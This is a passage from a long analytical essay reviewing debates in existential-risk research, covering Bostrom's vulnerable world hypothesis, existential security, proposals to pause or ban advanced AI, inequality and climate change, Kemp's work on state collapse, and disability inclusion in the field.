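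The harm from mistaken arrests could be much greater. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt mass destruction whatever the punishment, which means at least 8,000 people worldwide. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag eight million, or a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter after a few great cities had been destroyed. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

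### Thought experiment or policy advice?

Cremer and Kemp call this system Bostrom's "preferred solution", though he never calls it that. He regards the hypothesis as an open question and offers no judgement on the overall balance of arguments. He warns that surveillance could help despots to suppress rebellion, and that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, it could mean "game over for political progress". A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that criticises the hypothesis, stressed that Bostrom claims only that mass surveillance would be necessary if somebody invented something like a pathogen that any malicious person could use to kill billions.

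The paper opens with a box headed "Policy Implications", where Bostrom writes that civilisation "would need" real-time worldwide surveillance to have a general ability to survive such inventions. In the same box he proposes milder measures against particular dangers, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and limiting DNA manufacture to a few closely monitored companies. Cremer and Kemp quote the passage on surveillance but leave out the milder measures.

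They reply that Bostrom published the paper in *Global Policy* rather than a philosophy journal, and promoted its argument in a TED talk, a podcast and the magazine *Aeon*. The box is weak evidence of his intentions, because *Global Policy* routinely prints one with its research articles. The *Aeon* article is stronger evidence because it gave policy advice, though cautiously worded. It advised readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation".

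Even with its conditions, Bostrom's argument applies before anyone invents a technology that would destroy civilization by default. He says the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable, and he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He adds that states might act too late if they waited for proof, since they have failed for decades to remove the obvious danger of nuclear war. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to start building these powers now.

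Bostrom devotes most of the paper to that reason and only about a paragraph to the drawbacks, which he considers well known. But a permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by his own definition, whereas the death of 15% of humanity might not be. He needed to ask how likely his remedy was to produce the worse outcome before advising anyone in power. He does concede that better domestic surveillance could make conflict between states more dangerous, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with strong control over their citizens.

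### Who speaks for humanity?

The political scientist Nathan Sears thought the language of security could serve humanity better than it has served nations. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a policy framework that would protect humankind as a whole instead of the state. Its central value is human survival, including that of future generations. States and global institutions would provide the protection, partly through resilience and mutual restraint. For example, two nuclear powers that reduced their arsenals together would be providing security, although a traditional strategist might think each had become less secure.

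In his doctoral dissertation, Sears asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action against threats to everyone. In a summary reprinted in *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, he argues that because no world authority can speak for humanity, action depends on whether the great powers agree. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, but wanted to keep its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs, refused to submit to inspections on those terms, and the arms race continued.

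Tom Hobson of CSER and Olaf Corry of the University of Leeds admire Sears's work but fear where it could lead. In *Existential security* (2023), they question his choice of "humanity" as the thing to protect. European empires often excluded the people they conquered from full humanity, and even an inclusive use of the word can hide how unequally people cause and suffer danger. More recent defenders of the framework still describe humanity as "a single group worthy of collective survival" (Lewis-Jones 2025, *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*). Hobson and Corry argue that the real power lies with whoever defines the group and chooses its protectors, probably a security elite in the strongest countries.

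They also distinguish a threat from a risk. A threat, such as an approaching army, has an identifiable source and eventually ends. A risk is a possibility of future harm, so it may never end, and a government that treats risks as threats could justify emergency measures indefinitely. Bostrom's proposal illustrates this, because there could always be another catastrophic technology left to invent.

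Hobson and Corry's objection is less damaging to Sears than to Bostrom, because mutual restraint limits what governments may do, while worldwide surveillance greatly extends it. But Sears's finding about the great powers supports their objection, because if only powerful states can act for humanity, they can also decide what acting for humanity means. In 2003, for example, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have.

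*Against Aschenbrenner* applies Sears's ideas to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays urged the United States to stay ahead of China in building superintelligence. It argues that treating a danger as a national security contest tends to make it worse, while treating it as a danger to all humanity favours collaboration and restraint. Emergency politics can therefore speed up a dangerous technology as well as suppress liberty.

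### The trap

Cremer and Kemp think the techno-utopian approach leaves humanity in a trap. If people keep inventing things, they may create a technology so dangerous that they need worldwide surveillance to survive it. If they stop, they will never reach technological maturity, and Bostrom counts that failure as an existential catastrophe too. He repeats this in the 2019 paper, calling a general halt to technological development hardly realistic and harmful enough to be "an existential catastrophe in its own right".

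Bostrom's argument counts only against stopping all technological development, or stopping it for ever. He accepts that giving up especially dangerous lines of research can make sense, and tells scientists not to work on biological weapons or on laser methods that would make it easier to enrich uranium. His values also permit a very long pause. In his 2003 paper he calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. Ten million years is 1% of a billion, and the future he had in mind could last for more than a billion years. A total utilitarian who thought that a fifty-year pause would make AI even slightly safer should therefore support it.

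Bostrom's classification of existential risks includes permanent technological stagnation even when people choose it, and a long pause might become permanent. Someone who shares his hopes for the future therefore has an extra reason to oppose strict bans, and should disclose it when advising governments.

Some readers of Cremer and Kemp's paper thought they opposed economic growth or technological progress in general. Another reader replied that Cremer and Kemp wanted the option of stopping particular technologies, much as many places have banned government use of facial recognition.

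### Is technology unstoppable?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a path that people can do little to change. Bostrom has conjectured that, unless development stops altogether, humanity will eventually acquire every important basic capability. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, offers a more careful version in which military and economic competition selects technologies. On this view, a society may refuse a powerful weapon, but its rivals will build it and gain an advantage, so the refusal does not last.

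Cremer and Kemp accept that competition matters but think it leaves people more choice. They note that some societies used glass and steam engines in ceremonies for centuries before finding practical uses for them. In early industrial Britain, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired engines, but factory owners chose coal because they could put the engines in towns, where poor workers were plentiful. These examples show that people do not always adopt the best machine, but they are weaker evidence about weapons, because a factory owner who chooses a worse engine loses some profit, while a state that chooses a worse weapon may lose a war.

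Bostrom and others recommend differential technological development instead of bans, so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that this is easier than a ban, and ask how anyone can tell years in advance which inventions will be dangerous.

Bostrom's best answer is that the policy works even if determinism is true, because the order of inventions still matters. Suppose a method of making deadly viruses will arrive in ten years and a reliable defence in fifteen, with a 2% chance of catastrophe in each year between the two. The risk over the five-year gap is about 10%. If extra funding brings the defence forward by three years and a shortage of funding delays the weapon by one, the gap shrinks to one year and the risk to 2%, even though nobody has permanently stopped either technology.

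Jonas Sandbrink, Dafoe and three colleagues developed the case further in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They point to clean energy, where governments could pay for better solar panels and wind turbines without first agreeing on a worldwide ban on coal. One country or foundation can begin alone, whereas a ban may fail if one important country refuses to join. This answers Cremer and Kemp's question about feasibility. On foresight, Bostrom replies that researchers can sometimes tell which technologies are dangerous before developing them, as if the balls in his urn had different textures. But he admits that the policy offers no lasting solution where attack remains easier than defence.

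AI is a difficult case because the same invention can be protective and dangerous. Researchers concerned with safety helped to develop training from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to shape a model's behaviour, and this method also turned language models into popular products. Some founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about extinction and thought that careful developers should reach advanced AI first. Tallinn, one of CSER's founders, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Other companies were already working on advanced AI, so nobody can say how much sooner it arrived because of these efforts. But this is the clearest example of the response risk that Cremer and Kemp feared, and it began with a plan to build technology safely rather than with a state of emergency.

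### What the weather treaty proves

Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 convention against the hostile use of environmental modification as evidence that states can stop a technology. From 1967 to 1972 the United States had secretly seeded clouds over supply routes in South-East Asia to prolong the monsoon and wash out the roads. Cremer and Kemp say the convention seems to have curtailed further research.

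The 1976 convention against weather warfare is only limited evidence that states will give up dangerous technology. American forces stopped seeding clouds in 1972, after newspapers reported the operation and four years before the United Nations adopted the convention. The convention prohibits only hostile uses with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. It protects peaceful uses and does not ban research, and China now runs a very large programme to increase rain and prevent hail. American research declined partly because scientists could not show that cloud seeding worked well. States gave up a weapon of doubtful value, which is much easier than giving up one that is highly effective or profitable.

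Other agreements have had more mixed results. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme to employ tens of thousands of people. The 1987 Montreal Protocol led nearly every country to abandon the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Companies had developed substitutes, so the ban cost them less. In that case, the two policies that Cremer and Kemp present as rivals worked together, because a safer technology made it possible to prohibit a dangerous one.

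Timing may also matter, because waiting until everyone agrees that a technology is dangerous might mean waiting until too many people depend on it. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a Forum post that builds on Sears, argues that states adopted and then kept nuclear weapons partly because people at first disagreed about whether the weapons threatened all humanity or called for extraordinary measures. The post suggests that the same could be true of climate engineering and possibly of AI.

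### Stopping AI

In 2021 Cremer and Kemp complained that scholars rarely asked how to stop dangerous developments. Ord's book, and a British policy report that drew on it, recommended research on making advanced AI safe, but not a moratorium or a survey of citizens. Cremer and Kemp noticed that researchers in the field were much more willing to stop dangerous virus experiments. They suspected that researchers treated AI differently because it was central to the techno-utopian future.

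That complaint is now out of date. In December 2022 Katja Grace, who surveys AI experts about the risks, published *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, an essay urging people worried about extinction to take the option seriously. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Musk and Buterin had funded, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and more than 30,000 people signed. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Much of the pressure to stop has come from the community that Cremer and Kemp criticised, and the statement's requirement of public support resembles their demand for public approval.

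The idea has also reached the US Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), in the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, as *Newsweek* reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). A senator cannot legally declare a national emergency, but describing AI as one is a call for the kind of response that Kemp warned about.

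In other ways the proposal avoids the danger. Its sponsors introduced it as an ordinary bill, which leaves time for hearings and objections, whereas the Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks. It would also restrict a few powerful companies more than ordinary citizens. The use of an ordinary bill would probably not satisfy Kemp. He finds ordinary laws passed in reaction to a threat potentially more worrying than formal emergency powers, and many emergency constitutions impose time limits that an ordinary law can omit.

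How intrusive a ban on AI would be depends on how it is enforced. Advanced AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, so inspectors could monitor large data centres without monitoring the public. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose stricter rules in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), under which nobody could own more than about eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Yudkowsky had already written in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Bostrom had similarly argued in 2002 that states might have to violate another country's sovereignty to stop an extinction-level technology. Cremer and Kemp list that argument among the field's dangerous ideas, and a ban on AI could revive it as a case for pre-emptive strikes.

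Enforcement would become steadily more intrusive as better methods allowed dangerous systems to be built with fewer chips. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that improved methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year. If a dangerous system needed 100,000 chips today and that rate continued, it would need about 400 after five years and fewer than two after ten. A ban that also closed research programmes would slow the trend, but governments would then have to police what scientists study and publish.

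Congress could limit these dangers by making the law expire unless renewed, confining inspections to large data centres, and letting companies and researchers challenge inspections in court. These limits would work best in the early years. If the computing requirement kept falling, Congress would eventually have to choose between an ineffective ban and inspecting computers in people's homes.

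## Does injustice make global catastrophe more likely?

Natalie Jones argues in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (2023) that researchers have concentrated too much on individuals who could cause a catastrophe. Such people might do so by error, for instance by letting an altered virus escape from a laboratory, or by terror, as a doomsday cult might. Martin Rees popularised the two terms. Jones takes both dangers seriously, but objects that a field preoccupied with them will overlook the economic and political systems in which people act. It may also favour remedies that control individuals. A government would have reason to inspect home computers, for example, only if one person with a few chips could cause a catastrophe. Rees himself discussed an oppressive police state as a "deeply unpalatable" but possible safeguard against dangerous technology.

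Research on terrorism gives her some support. According to *Who shapes global risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman searched for groups with both the wish and the ability to destroy humanity, and found none. The post also describes a model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson in which a biological attacker must complete a series of difficult steps. Suppose there are five steps, and a lone attacker has a 10% chance of completing each, while a hostile state laboratory has an 80% chance. The lone attacker succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and the laboratory about once in three, so the laboratory would be more dangerous than even 10,000 lone attackers. But if better tools raised the lone attacker's chance to 50% at each step, eleven lone attackers would be about as dangerous as the laboratory.

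### Three separate claims

Jones makes three claims about injustice that people often run together:

- **Cause:** inequality helps to create catastrophic risk.
- **Burden:** the harm falls hardest on people with the least money and power.
- **Remedy:** policies can reduce risk and injustice at the same time.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. If the poor in a town live on low ground beside a river, they will suffer most when heavy rain floods the town, even if inequality did not cause the flood. If a rich landowner upstream had drained the marsh that used to absorb the water, and had bribed the inspectors, inequality would also be part of the cause. A flood wall paid for by a tax on the poor would reduce the risk of flooding but make the town less just.

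### Who heats the planet, and who suffers

Jones's main example is climate change. Between 1990 and 2015 the richest 10% of the world's people produced 52% of carbon emissions, and the poorest half produced 7%. The average person in the richest tenth therefore emitted about 37 times as much as the average person in the poorest half. About half of the richest tenth's emissions came from people in North America and the European Union, and a fifth from people in China and India.

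Newer figures depend on how researchers assign emissions to people. The usual method counts the emissions from what each person consumes. The World Inequality Database (2025) also reports emissions by ownership, which assigns a cement company's emissions to its shareholders instead of the people who buy the cement. The Evatt Foundation, an Australian research institute, gives both sets of shares of emissions from the same inequality report.

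| Method | Richest 10% | Poorest half | Ratio per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total emissions, 1990–2015 (Jones) | 52% | 7% | About 37 to 1 |
| By consumption (Evatt Foundation) | 47% | 10% | About 24 to 1 |
| By ownership of capital (Evatt Foundation) | 77% | 3% | About 130 to 1 |

The smaller ratio for consumption does not prove that the gap has narrowed, because the two sets of figures come from different researchers and cover different periods. Oxfam's *Climate Plunder* (2025) found that the share of the richest 1% rose by 13% between 1990 and 2023, while that of the poorest half fell by 3%.

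The United States produced about 25% of the carbon dioxide emitted from 1751 to 2017. The European Union and Britain together produced 22%, China 12.7%, and India, Africa and South America about 3% each. In 2021 Carbon Brief, a climate news site, counted from 1850 and included deforestation, which lowered the American share to about 20% and put Brazil among the five largest emitters. In 2024 it estimated that China's historical emissions had passed those of the European Union's current members.

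There is strong evidence that climate change harms poorer people most. Relative to their incomes, the poorest half of humanity bears about 75% of the income losses from climate change, according to the Evatt Foundation. Jones also describes this pattern within countries. In Britain, coastal floods threaten deprived communities most, partly because many are former industrial ports and declining resorts. During the Californian wildfires of 2018 to 2020, private firefighters protected rich people's houses while prisoners worked in the public crews.

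One of her figures needs correcting. She writes that global warming has probably worsened global economic inequality by 25% over fifty years. The study she cites, by Noah Diffenbaugh and Marshall Burke, estimated that the income ratio between the richest and poorest tenths of the world's population, ranked by their countries' average incomes, was 25% larger than it would have been without warming. Inequality between countries fell over the period, and warming probably slowed the fall.

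### Does inequality cause the warming?

Unequal emissions are not evidence that inequality causes climate change. Ten tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by the same amount whether ten people emit one tonne each or one of them emits half. Benedikt Bruckner and colleagues calculated in 2022 that lifting over a billion people out of extreme poverty would raise the world's emissions by about 2% rather than reduce them, though that rise is too small to justify the fear that justice for the poorest would ruin the climate.

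The better argument is that inequality makes warming harder to stop. Jones gives three examples from the rules of the world economy. Investment treaties let foreign companies sue governments over carbon taxes or refused drilling permits, and a poor country that cannot afford the lawyers may drop the policy. Debt leaves poor governments little to spend, and after a storm they often have to borrow more to rebuild. Patents can keep clean technology from the countries that need it most.

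The argument about debt is the strongest, though her figures are muddled. She says that developing countries' debts to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and other governments rose to 170% of their GDP in 2019, or more than $8 trillion. That would make their combined GDP less than $5 trillion, but China's alone was about $14 trillion. The percentage seems to cover all their debts, including domestic and private ones. Her figures for repayments are more useful. By 2018, repayments took more than 10% of developing countries' government revenue on average, and up to 70% in some countries. Patents now look like a smaller obstacle. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of cheap Chinese solar panels in 2024 without any waiver of intellectual property. A poor country's larger problem is often the interest on the money it borrows to buy the panels.

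Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, adds political power as a factor. He describes how fossil-fuel companies suppressed their own climate research, paid scientists and fake community groups to spread doubt, and lobbied against international agreements. Ordinary people who drove cars or heated their homes did none of this. If he is right, governments might have acted sooner if political influence had been more equal. That is plausible but hard to test, since voters have also defeated climate policies without corporate sabotage, as with the French speed limit.

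### Climate policies that harm the poor

Reducing emissions can deepen injustice. Jones cites hydroelectric dams that displaced poor communities, including some in Guatemala, Vietnam and Mozambique. Ethanol subsidies diverted food crops to fuel and raised food prices. Closing coal mines without retraining the miners can ruin whole towns, and demand for electric cars has brought destructive lithium mining to poor communities.

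She thinks better policies can avoid most of this, for example by protecting workers' livelihoods during the switch to clean energy. Kemp agrees that the harms are real but considers them much smaller than those of fossil fuels. He cites an estimate that fine particles from burning fossil fuels killed 10.2 million people in 2012. A 2023 study led by Jos Lelieveld estimated about 5 million deaths a year, which would still make clean energy one of the largest health measures available.

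Jones treats emission cuts as a burden that countries should share justly, whereas Kemp thinks the gains in health and energy security usually exceed the cost, particularly in poorer countries. Kemp also thinks debates about fair shares rest on the mistaken idea that whoever acts first loses. His view makes cooperation look easier, but the question of fairness remains because a country can gain from solar power over thirty years and still be unable to pay for it this year.

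### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Governments wrote a principle of justice into the first climate treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention of 1992. It assigns countries "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", meaning that every country should act but developed countries should take the lead. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol applied this strictly by setting binding emissions limits only for industrialised countries. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement every country makes a pledge, and poorer ones can make theirs depend on outside support.

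Jones thinks other fields should learn from what happened next. Rich governments, especially the American one, treated fairness as an obstacle and offered little help. Poorer countries would not limit their development on those terms, and the dispute has delayed action for thirty years. It continued at the 2024 climate conference, where rich countries agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035, though many poorer countries had asked for $1.3 trillion.

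The same history can also suggest that a principle of justice helps negotiators only if enough of them accept how it is applied. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol's list of industrialised countries dated from 1992, and China overtook the United States as the largest annual emitter about fourteen years later. Jones accepts that many people came to see the list as outdated. Treating poor countries unfairly made agreement harder, but so did a fixed rule that the United States, the largest historical emitter, thought unfair.

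### Pandemics, nuclear war, AI and asteroids

Jones calls climate change illustrative of global catastrophic risk in general, and asks other researchers to examine the other risks. How well the example generalises matters a great deal, because Ord gives climate change only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Kemp thinks Ord and MacAskill reached their reassuring conclusions by answering easier questions. Ord asked whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and MacAskill asked whether it would make large-scale farming impossible. In Kemp's view, neither examined how warming might combine with war and disease. But Kemp also says nobody knows whether warming could lead to extinction, so a general claim about injustice needs evidence from other hazards.

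| Hazard | Does inequality help to cause it? | Who suffers most? | Can one policy reduce risk and injustice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes, by delaying action | Poor people | Often |
| Pandemics | Partly, through distrust and weak health care | Usually poor people | Often |
| Nuclear war | Little evidence | Countries at war, then food importers | Yes, if states disarm |
| Advanced AI | Partly, through concentrated control | Everyone, in an extinction | Sometimes |
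| Asteroids | No | People near the impact, then poor people | Rarely |

The claim that injustice makes global catastrophe more likely fits pandemics best. By the end of 2021, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, while rich countries were giving third doses. A study led by Sam Moore of the University of Warwick estimated that sharing the vaccines equally would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths by then.

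Injustice has also weakened the world's preparation for pandemics. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO), after an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians could not have afforded. Other countries could no longer track the virus there. In 2011 WHO members agreed that countries would share flu samples and that manufacturers would provide some of their vaccines and medicines in return. This is better evidence than the climate talks for Jones's view that fairness can make everyone safer, because a specific injustice stopped the cooperation and a concession helped to restore it.

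Nuclear war is harder to attribute to injustice. The harm would be extremely unfair, since most of the five billion deaths that researchers expect from a full-scale war would come from hunger, largely in countries that had not fought. The weapons have already harmed the people of the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 of them. But economic inequality explains little of the risk of war. The United States and the Soviet Union, which built the largest arsenals, became rivals as rough military equals, and Soviet incomes were fairly equal. If inequality matters here, it is inequality of power, because a handful of leaders can decide for everyone whether to use the weapons.

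Power is also the main issue with advanced AI, which a few companies control. Human extinction would kill the companies' owners too, so the harm would be unequally shared only in lesser disasters. Kemp points out that slowing AI down would reduce present harms such as surveillance and disinformation as well as the risk of losing control. Letting everyone download the most powerful models, by contrast, would spread their benefits more equally but also make them available to anyone who wanted to design a pathogen.

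Social systems don't cause asteroid strikes, so questions of justice arise only in the response. In February 2025 astronomers briefly gave an asteroid called 2024 YR4 a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before new observations all but ruled out an impact. The places it could have hit lay along a line from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia, while the space agencies able to deflect it were mostly elsewhere. Too weak a push could have moved the point of impact from one country to another, so the countries on the line would have had a strong claim to a say in the response.

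### Agents of Doom

Kemp's *Agents of Doom*, a 2021 BBC article, blames a small number of powerful organisations for most human-made catastrophic hazards. CSER's notice of the article summarises his explanation as "secretive, unchecked, power". Armed forces, fossil-fuel companies and large technology firms can create hazards that no individual could create alone, such as nuclear weapons and climate change, and they keep the profits while the public bears the risk. They can also hide what they know. *Who shapes global risk*, a summary of the article, gives the example of oil companies that knew about global warming for decades.

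Kemp finds this hopeful, because governments have fewer organisations to target if only a few are responsible. In 2025 he added an example from AI, where the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies building the most advanced systems, had signed a public warning that AI might cause human extinction.

Some of the evidence for concentration is weaker than it looks. Kemp notes that ten emitters account for over 75% of the world's cumulative emissions, but these are whole countries, and China and India alone contain more than a third of the world's population. *Who shapes global risk* suggests that the American military could be the largest contributor to global risk, partly because of its emissions. The researcher Neta Crawford estimated these emissions at about 59 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2017, roughly 0.1% of the world's total, so the military's nuclear weapons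 are a far better reason for the claim.

Concentrated power also makes its holders harder to control, as Kemp's account of the oil companies shows. Removing the present holders might not remove the competition that drives them. Kemp recognises this, writing that cuts to nuclear stockpiles since the 1980s have not prevented new arms races.

### Inequality and the fall of states

Kemp's larger argument that inequality causes disaster is historical. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) replaces the word "civilisation" with "Goliath", a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. The more than 300 states in his database, which covers the past 5,000 years, lasted 326 years on average, and empires of over a million square kilometres lasted only 155. Most ended without a societal collapse, which Kemp defines as government, the economy and population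 all falling apart fairly quickly and not soon recovering.

In his account, prosperity leads the rich to compete for status and offices. They take a growing share of the wealth and capture the state, while everyone else becomes poorer and less willing to defend it. A drought, disease or invasion then destroys a society that might once have survived it. His 2023 chapter gives the example of Caracol, a Maya city that went through two similar droughts. It got through one with few signs of trouble, but the other came after war and inequality had divided the city, and coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis.

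Caracol is useful evidence because the city and the severity of the drought were much the same both times. But war had changed as well as inequality, so one cannot tell which mattered more. The general claim is harder to defend. Kemp calls inequality the "constant variable" behind these collapses (quoted in the review in *The Irish Times*, 2025), but something present in every state cannot explain why one Chinese dynasty in his database lasted four years and the Byzantine Empire more than a thousand. He would need to show that inequality was higher, or rising faster, in the states that fell sooner.

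Even if inequality rose before each collapse, that would not show that it caused the collapse. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that inequality tends to grow during long periods of stability, and that wars, plagues and collapses reduce it. If so, most long-lived states would be very unequal when they fell, whatever the cause. The two explanations are difficult to separate because, as Kemp says, most of the records come from the richest few.

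He also uses that bias to argue that collapse often helped ordinary people. After Egypt's Old Kingdom fell, officials described horrors, but archaeologists have found richer tombs for people outside the elite. His modern example is Somalia, which lost its central government in 1991. Ten years later, maternal deaths had fallen by 30% and infant deaths by 24%, and most measures of welfare had improved even relative to its neighbours. He concludes that Somalia was "better off stateless". But about a quarter of a million people died in Somalia's 2011 famine. The same drought struck Kenya and Ethiopia, which had working governments, and the United Nations declared no famine in either.

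Reviewers disagreed most about the lessons for today. Stephen Harold Riggins, in *Peace Magazine* (2026), thought Kemp exaggerated the influence of inequality and that past collapses might be a poor guide to the future. Kemp says the modern world merely intensifies the past, but he also puts the chance of a global collapse by 2100 at between 20% and 50%, and expects it to be much worse than earlier ones. One hostile review quoted on Book Marks complained of "comforting 'progressive' orthodoxies". Ted Trainer, by contrast, accepted the diagnosis in *Resilience* (2026), but found Kemp's remedies, which include taxing wealth, cancelling debts and breaking up monopolies, "stunningly naive" in a world the rich already control. The *Irish Times* reviewer also found them too vague. If Kemp is right that elites capture the state, he has to explain why it would tax them.

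### Worlds that have already ended

In a 2020 article in the journal *International Relations*, Audra Mitchell, a political ecologist, and Aadita Chaudhury, a scholar of science and technology, argue that writers who warn of "the end of the world" usually mean the end of the world that white Western societies built. They point out that Indigenous peoples and the descendants of enslaved Africans have already lived through catastrophe on this scale, in the destruction of their own worlds. Mitchell and Chaudhury recommend the fiction, art and political thought in which these communities imagine their own futures.

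Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 56 million Indigenous people in the Americas died in the century or so after Columbus arrived. That was around 90% of the population there and 10% of humanity, which meets the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, though it happened slowly. A list of possible catastrophes that starts with nuclear weapons therefore omits one that has already happened. Diseases from Europe killed most of the people who died, and conquest, forced labour and hunger made people less able to survive the diseases.

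A longtermist can accept all this and still hold that extinction is different, because the survivors of a destroyed society can have descendants, recover languages and demand their land back, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. Mitchell and Chaudhury's point is a stronger objection to the word "recovery". Humanity as a whole recovered from the disaster in the Americas, in that the world's population and wealth later grew enormously, but many of the nations that suffered it did not. Counting only those totals would miss that loss, as Hobson and Corry feared.

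### When justice and safety compete

One of the last chapters of *Goliath's Curse* is titled "Fiat Justitia, Ne Pereat Mundus", or "let justice be done, lest the world perish". The title reverses an old maxim, "let justice be done, though the world perish". Kemp thinks justice is a means of survival. Many longtermists would answer that money and attention are limited, and that a cause can be good without being the best way to prevent extinction. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom warned against wasting scarce altruism on "a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

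Preventing catastrophes does compete for money with helping the world's poor, and which is the better use depends on whose lives one counts. Shulman and Thornley's package of protective measures would cost up to $400 billion and save at least five million lives on average, or one for every $80,000. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that malaria nets and similar measures save a life for about $5,000, mostly in Africa. Charities could not spend $400 billion at that price, but the first few billion would save about sixteen times as many living people if spent on such measures instead of the package. The American government could still prefer the package because it puts a much higher price on American lives, and a longtermist could prefer it for the sake of future generations.

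Longtermists also argue that extinction would end every struggle for justice. This is a good reason to think extinction would be worse than any single injustice, but a weaker reason to delay justice, because a child who dies of malaria this year also loses any chance of justice.

A few measures force a direct choice between safety and equality. Under the 1972 convention against biological weapons, states promised to help one another use biology for peaceful purposes. But about forty countries, most of them rich, coordinate limits on exports of equipment and organisms that could be used to make weapons. Developing countries have long complained that these limits hold back their medicine and industry. Exporters could meet part of the complaint by supplying vaccines, diagnostic tests and training, but if they kept withholding the most dangerous equipment and organisms, poorer countries would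 still depend on the exporters.

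## Does existential-risk research need more kinds of people and methods?

In *We Have to Include Everyone*, Wells-Jensen and Beard (2023) argue that the people a catastrophe would hit hardest may also know most about living through one. They make this argument about disabled people, then extend it to other groups that existential-risk research has mostly left out. Both write from experience, since Sheri Wells-Jensen, an American linguist, is blind, and SJ Beard of CSER is legally blind and neurodivergent.

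### The blind person in the fire

Wells-Jensen once visited a high-school theatre class where teams of students improvised a scene about a living-room fire in which one character was blind. In every version, somebody led, carried or dragged the blind character out, and that character never helped anyone else. But in a serious fire the lights may well fail, and smoke makes it hard to see, so somebody who moves around without sight every day might be the best person to lead the others out.

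Wells-Jensen and Beard accept special help in emergencies, such as wheelchair ramps on evacuation vehicles, but object to the assumption that people who need help cannot also give it. They think this assumption would do more damage after a global catastrophe. By one rule of thumb, natural disasters injure about three people for every one they kill, and wars about nine. At those rates, a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would injure 30% to 90% of it, which is between a third and all of the survivors. The ratios vary a great deal, and a famine or pandemic might follow neither. Still, many survivors of a nuclear war would be newly disabled, and a society trying to rebuild would need their work.

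How much disabled astronauts could do would depend partly on design. Under the "social model" of disability, a wheelchair user can't enter a building because it has stairs, not because of her body. Blind astronauts would need controls they could recognise by touch, which would also help a sighted crew if the lights failed.

There is less evidence about research itself. Wells-Jensen and Beard expect disabled people to share the open-mindedness and adaptability of good forecasters, but know of no one who has tested this. They also mention a survey that found autism, depression and similar conditions to be unusually common among readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. Many existential-risk researchers read the blog, but the survey covered its readers in general.

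Their best example of useful knowledge comes from bioethics. Many disabled people fear that transhumanist enhancement would remove their own differences first, and say they would rather have respect and accommodation than a cure. Wells-Jensen and Beard describe a "social model of enhancement", which lets people do more by giving them more opportunities to use the abilities they have. Researchers unfamiliar with this view might see the disappearance of a disability as obvious progress.

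They also give historical examples of the harm done by exclusion. In 1951 Alan Turing warned on BBC radio that machines might one day surpass human thought, a danger he called "remote but not astronomically remote". A few months later he reported a burglary, and the police investigated him for his relationship with a man. He died in 1954. They add that the Manhattan Project shut three refugee scientists, Szilard, Rotblat and Rabinowitch, out of many parts of its work. This example is less convincing, because all three worked on the project, and people took their later warnings about nuclear weapons seriously partly for that reason.

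Wells-Jensen and Beard conclude that the more people work on humanity's problems, the better the chance of solving them. An estimated 90% of disabled children in low- and middle-income countries do not go to school, which wastes a great deal of talent. But more scientists would also mean more people able to create dangerous technology. Turing, for example, helped to invent the machines he warned about. The argument is strongest for including more people in safety research and in decisions about technology.

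### The 2023 statement

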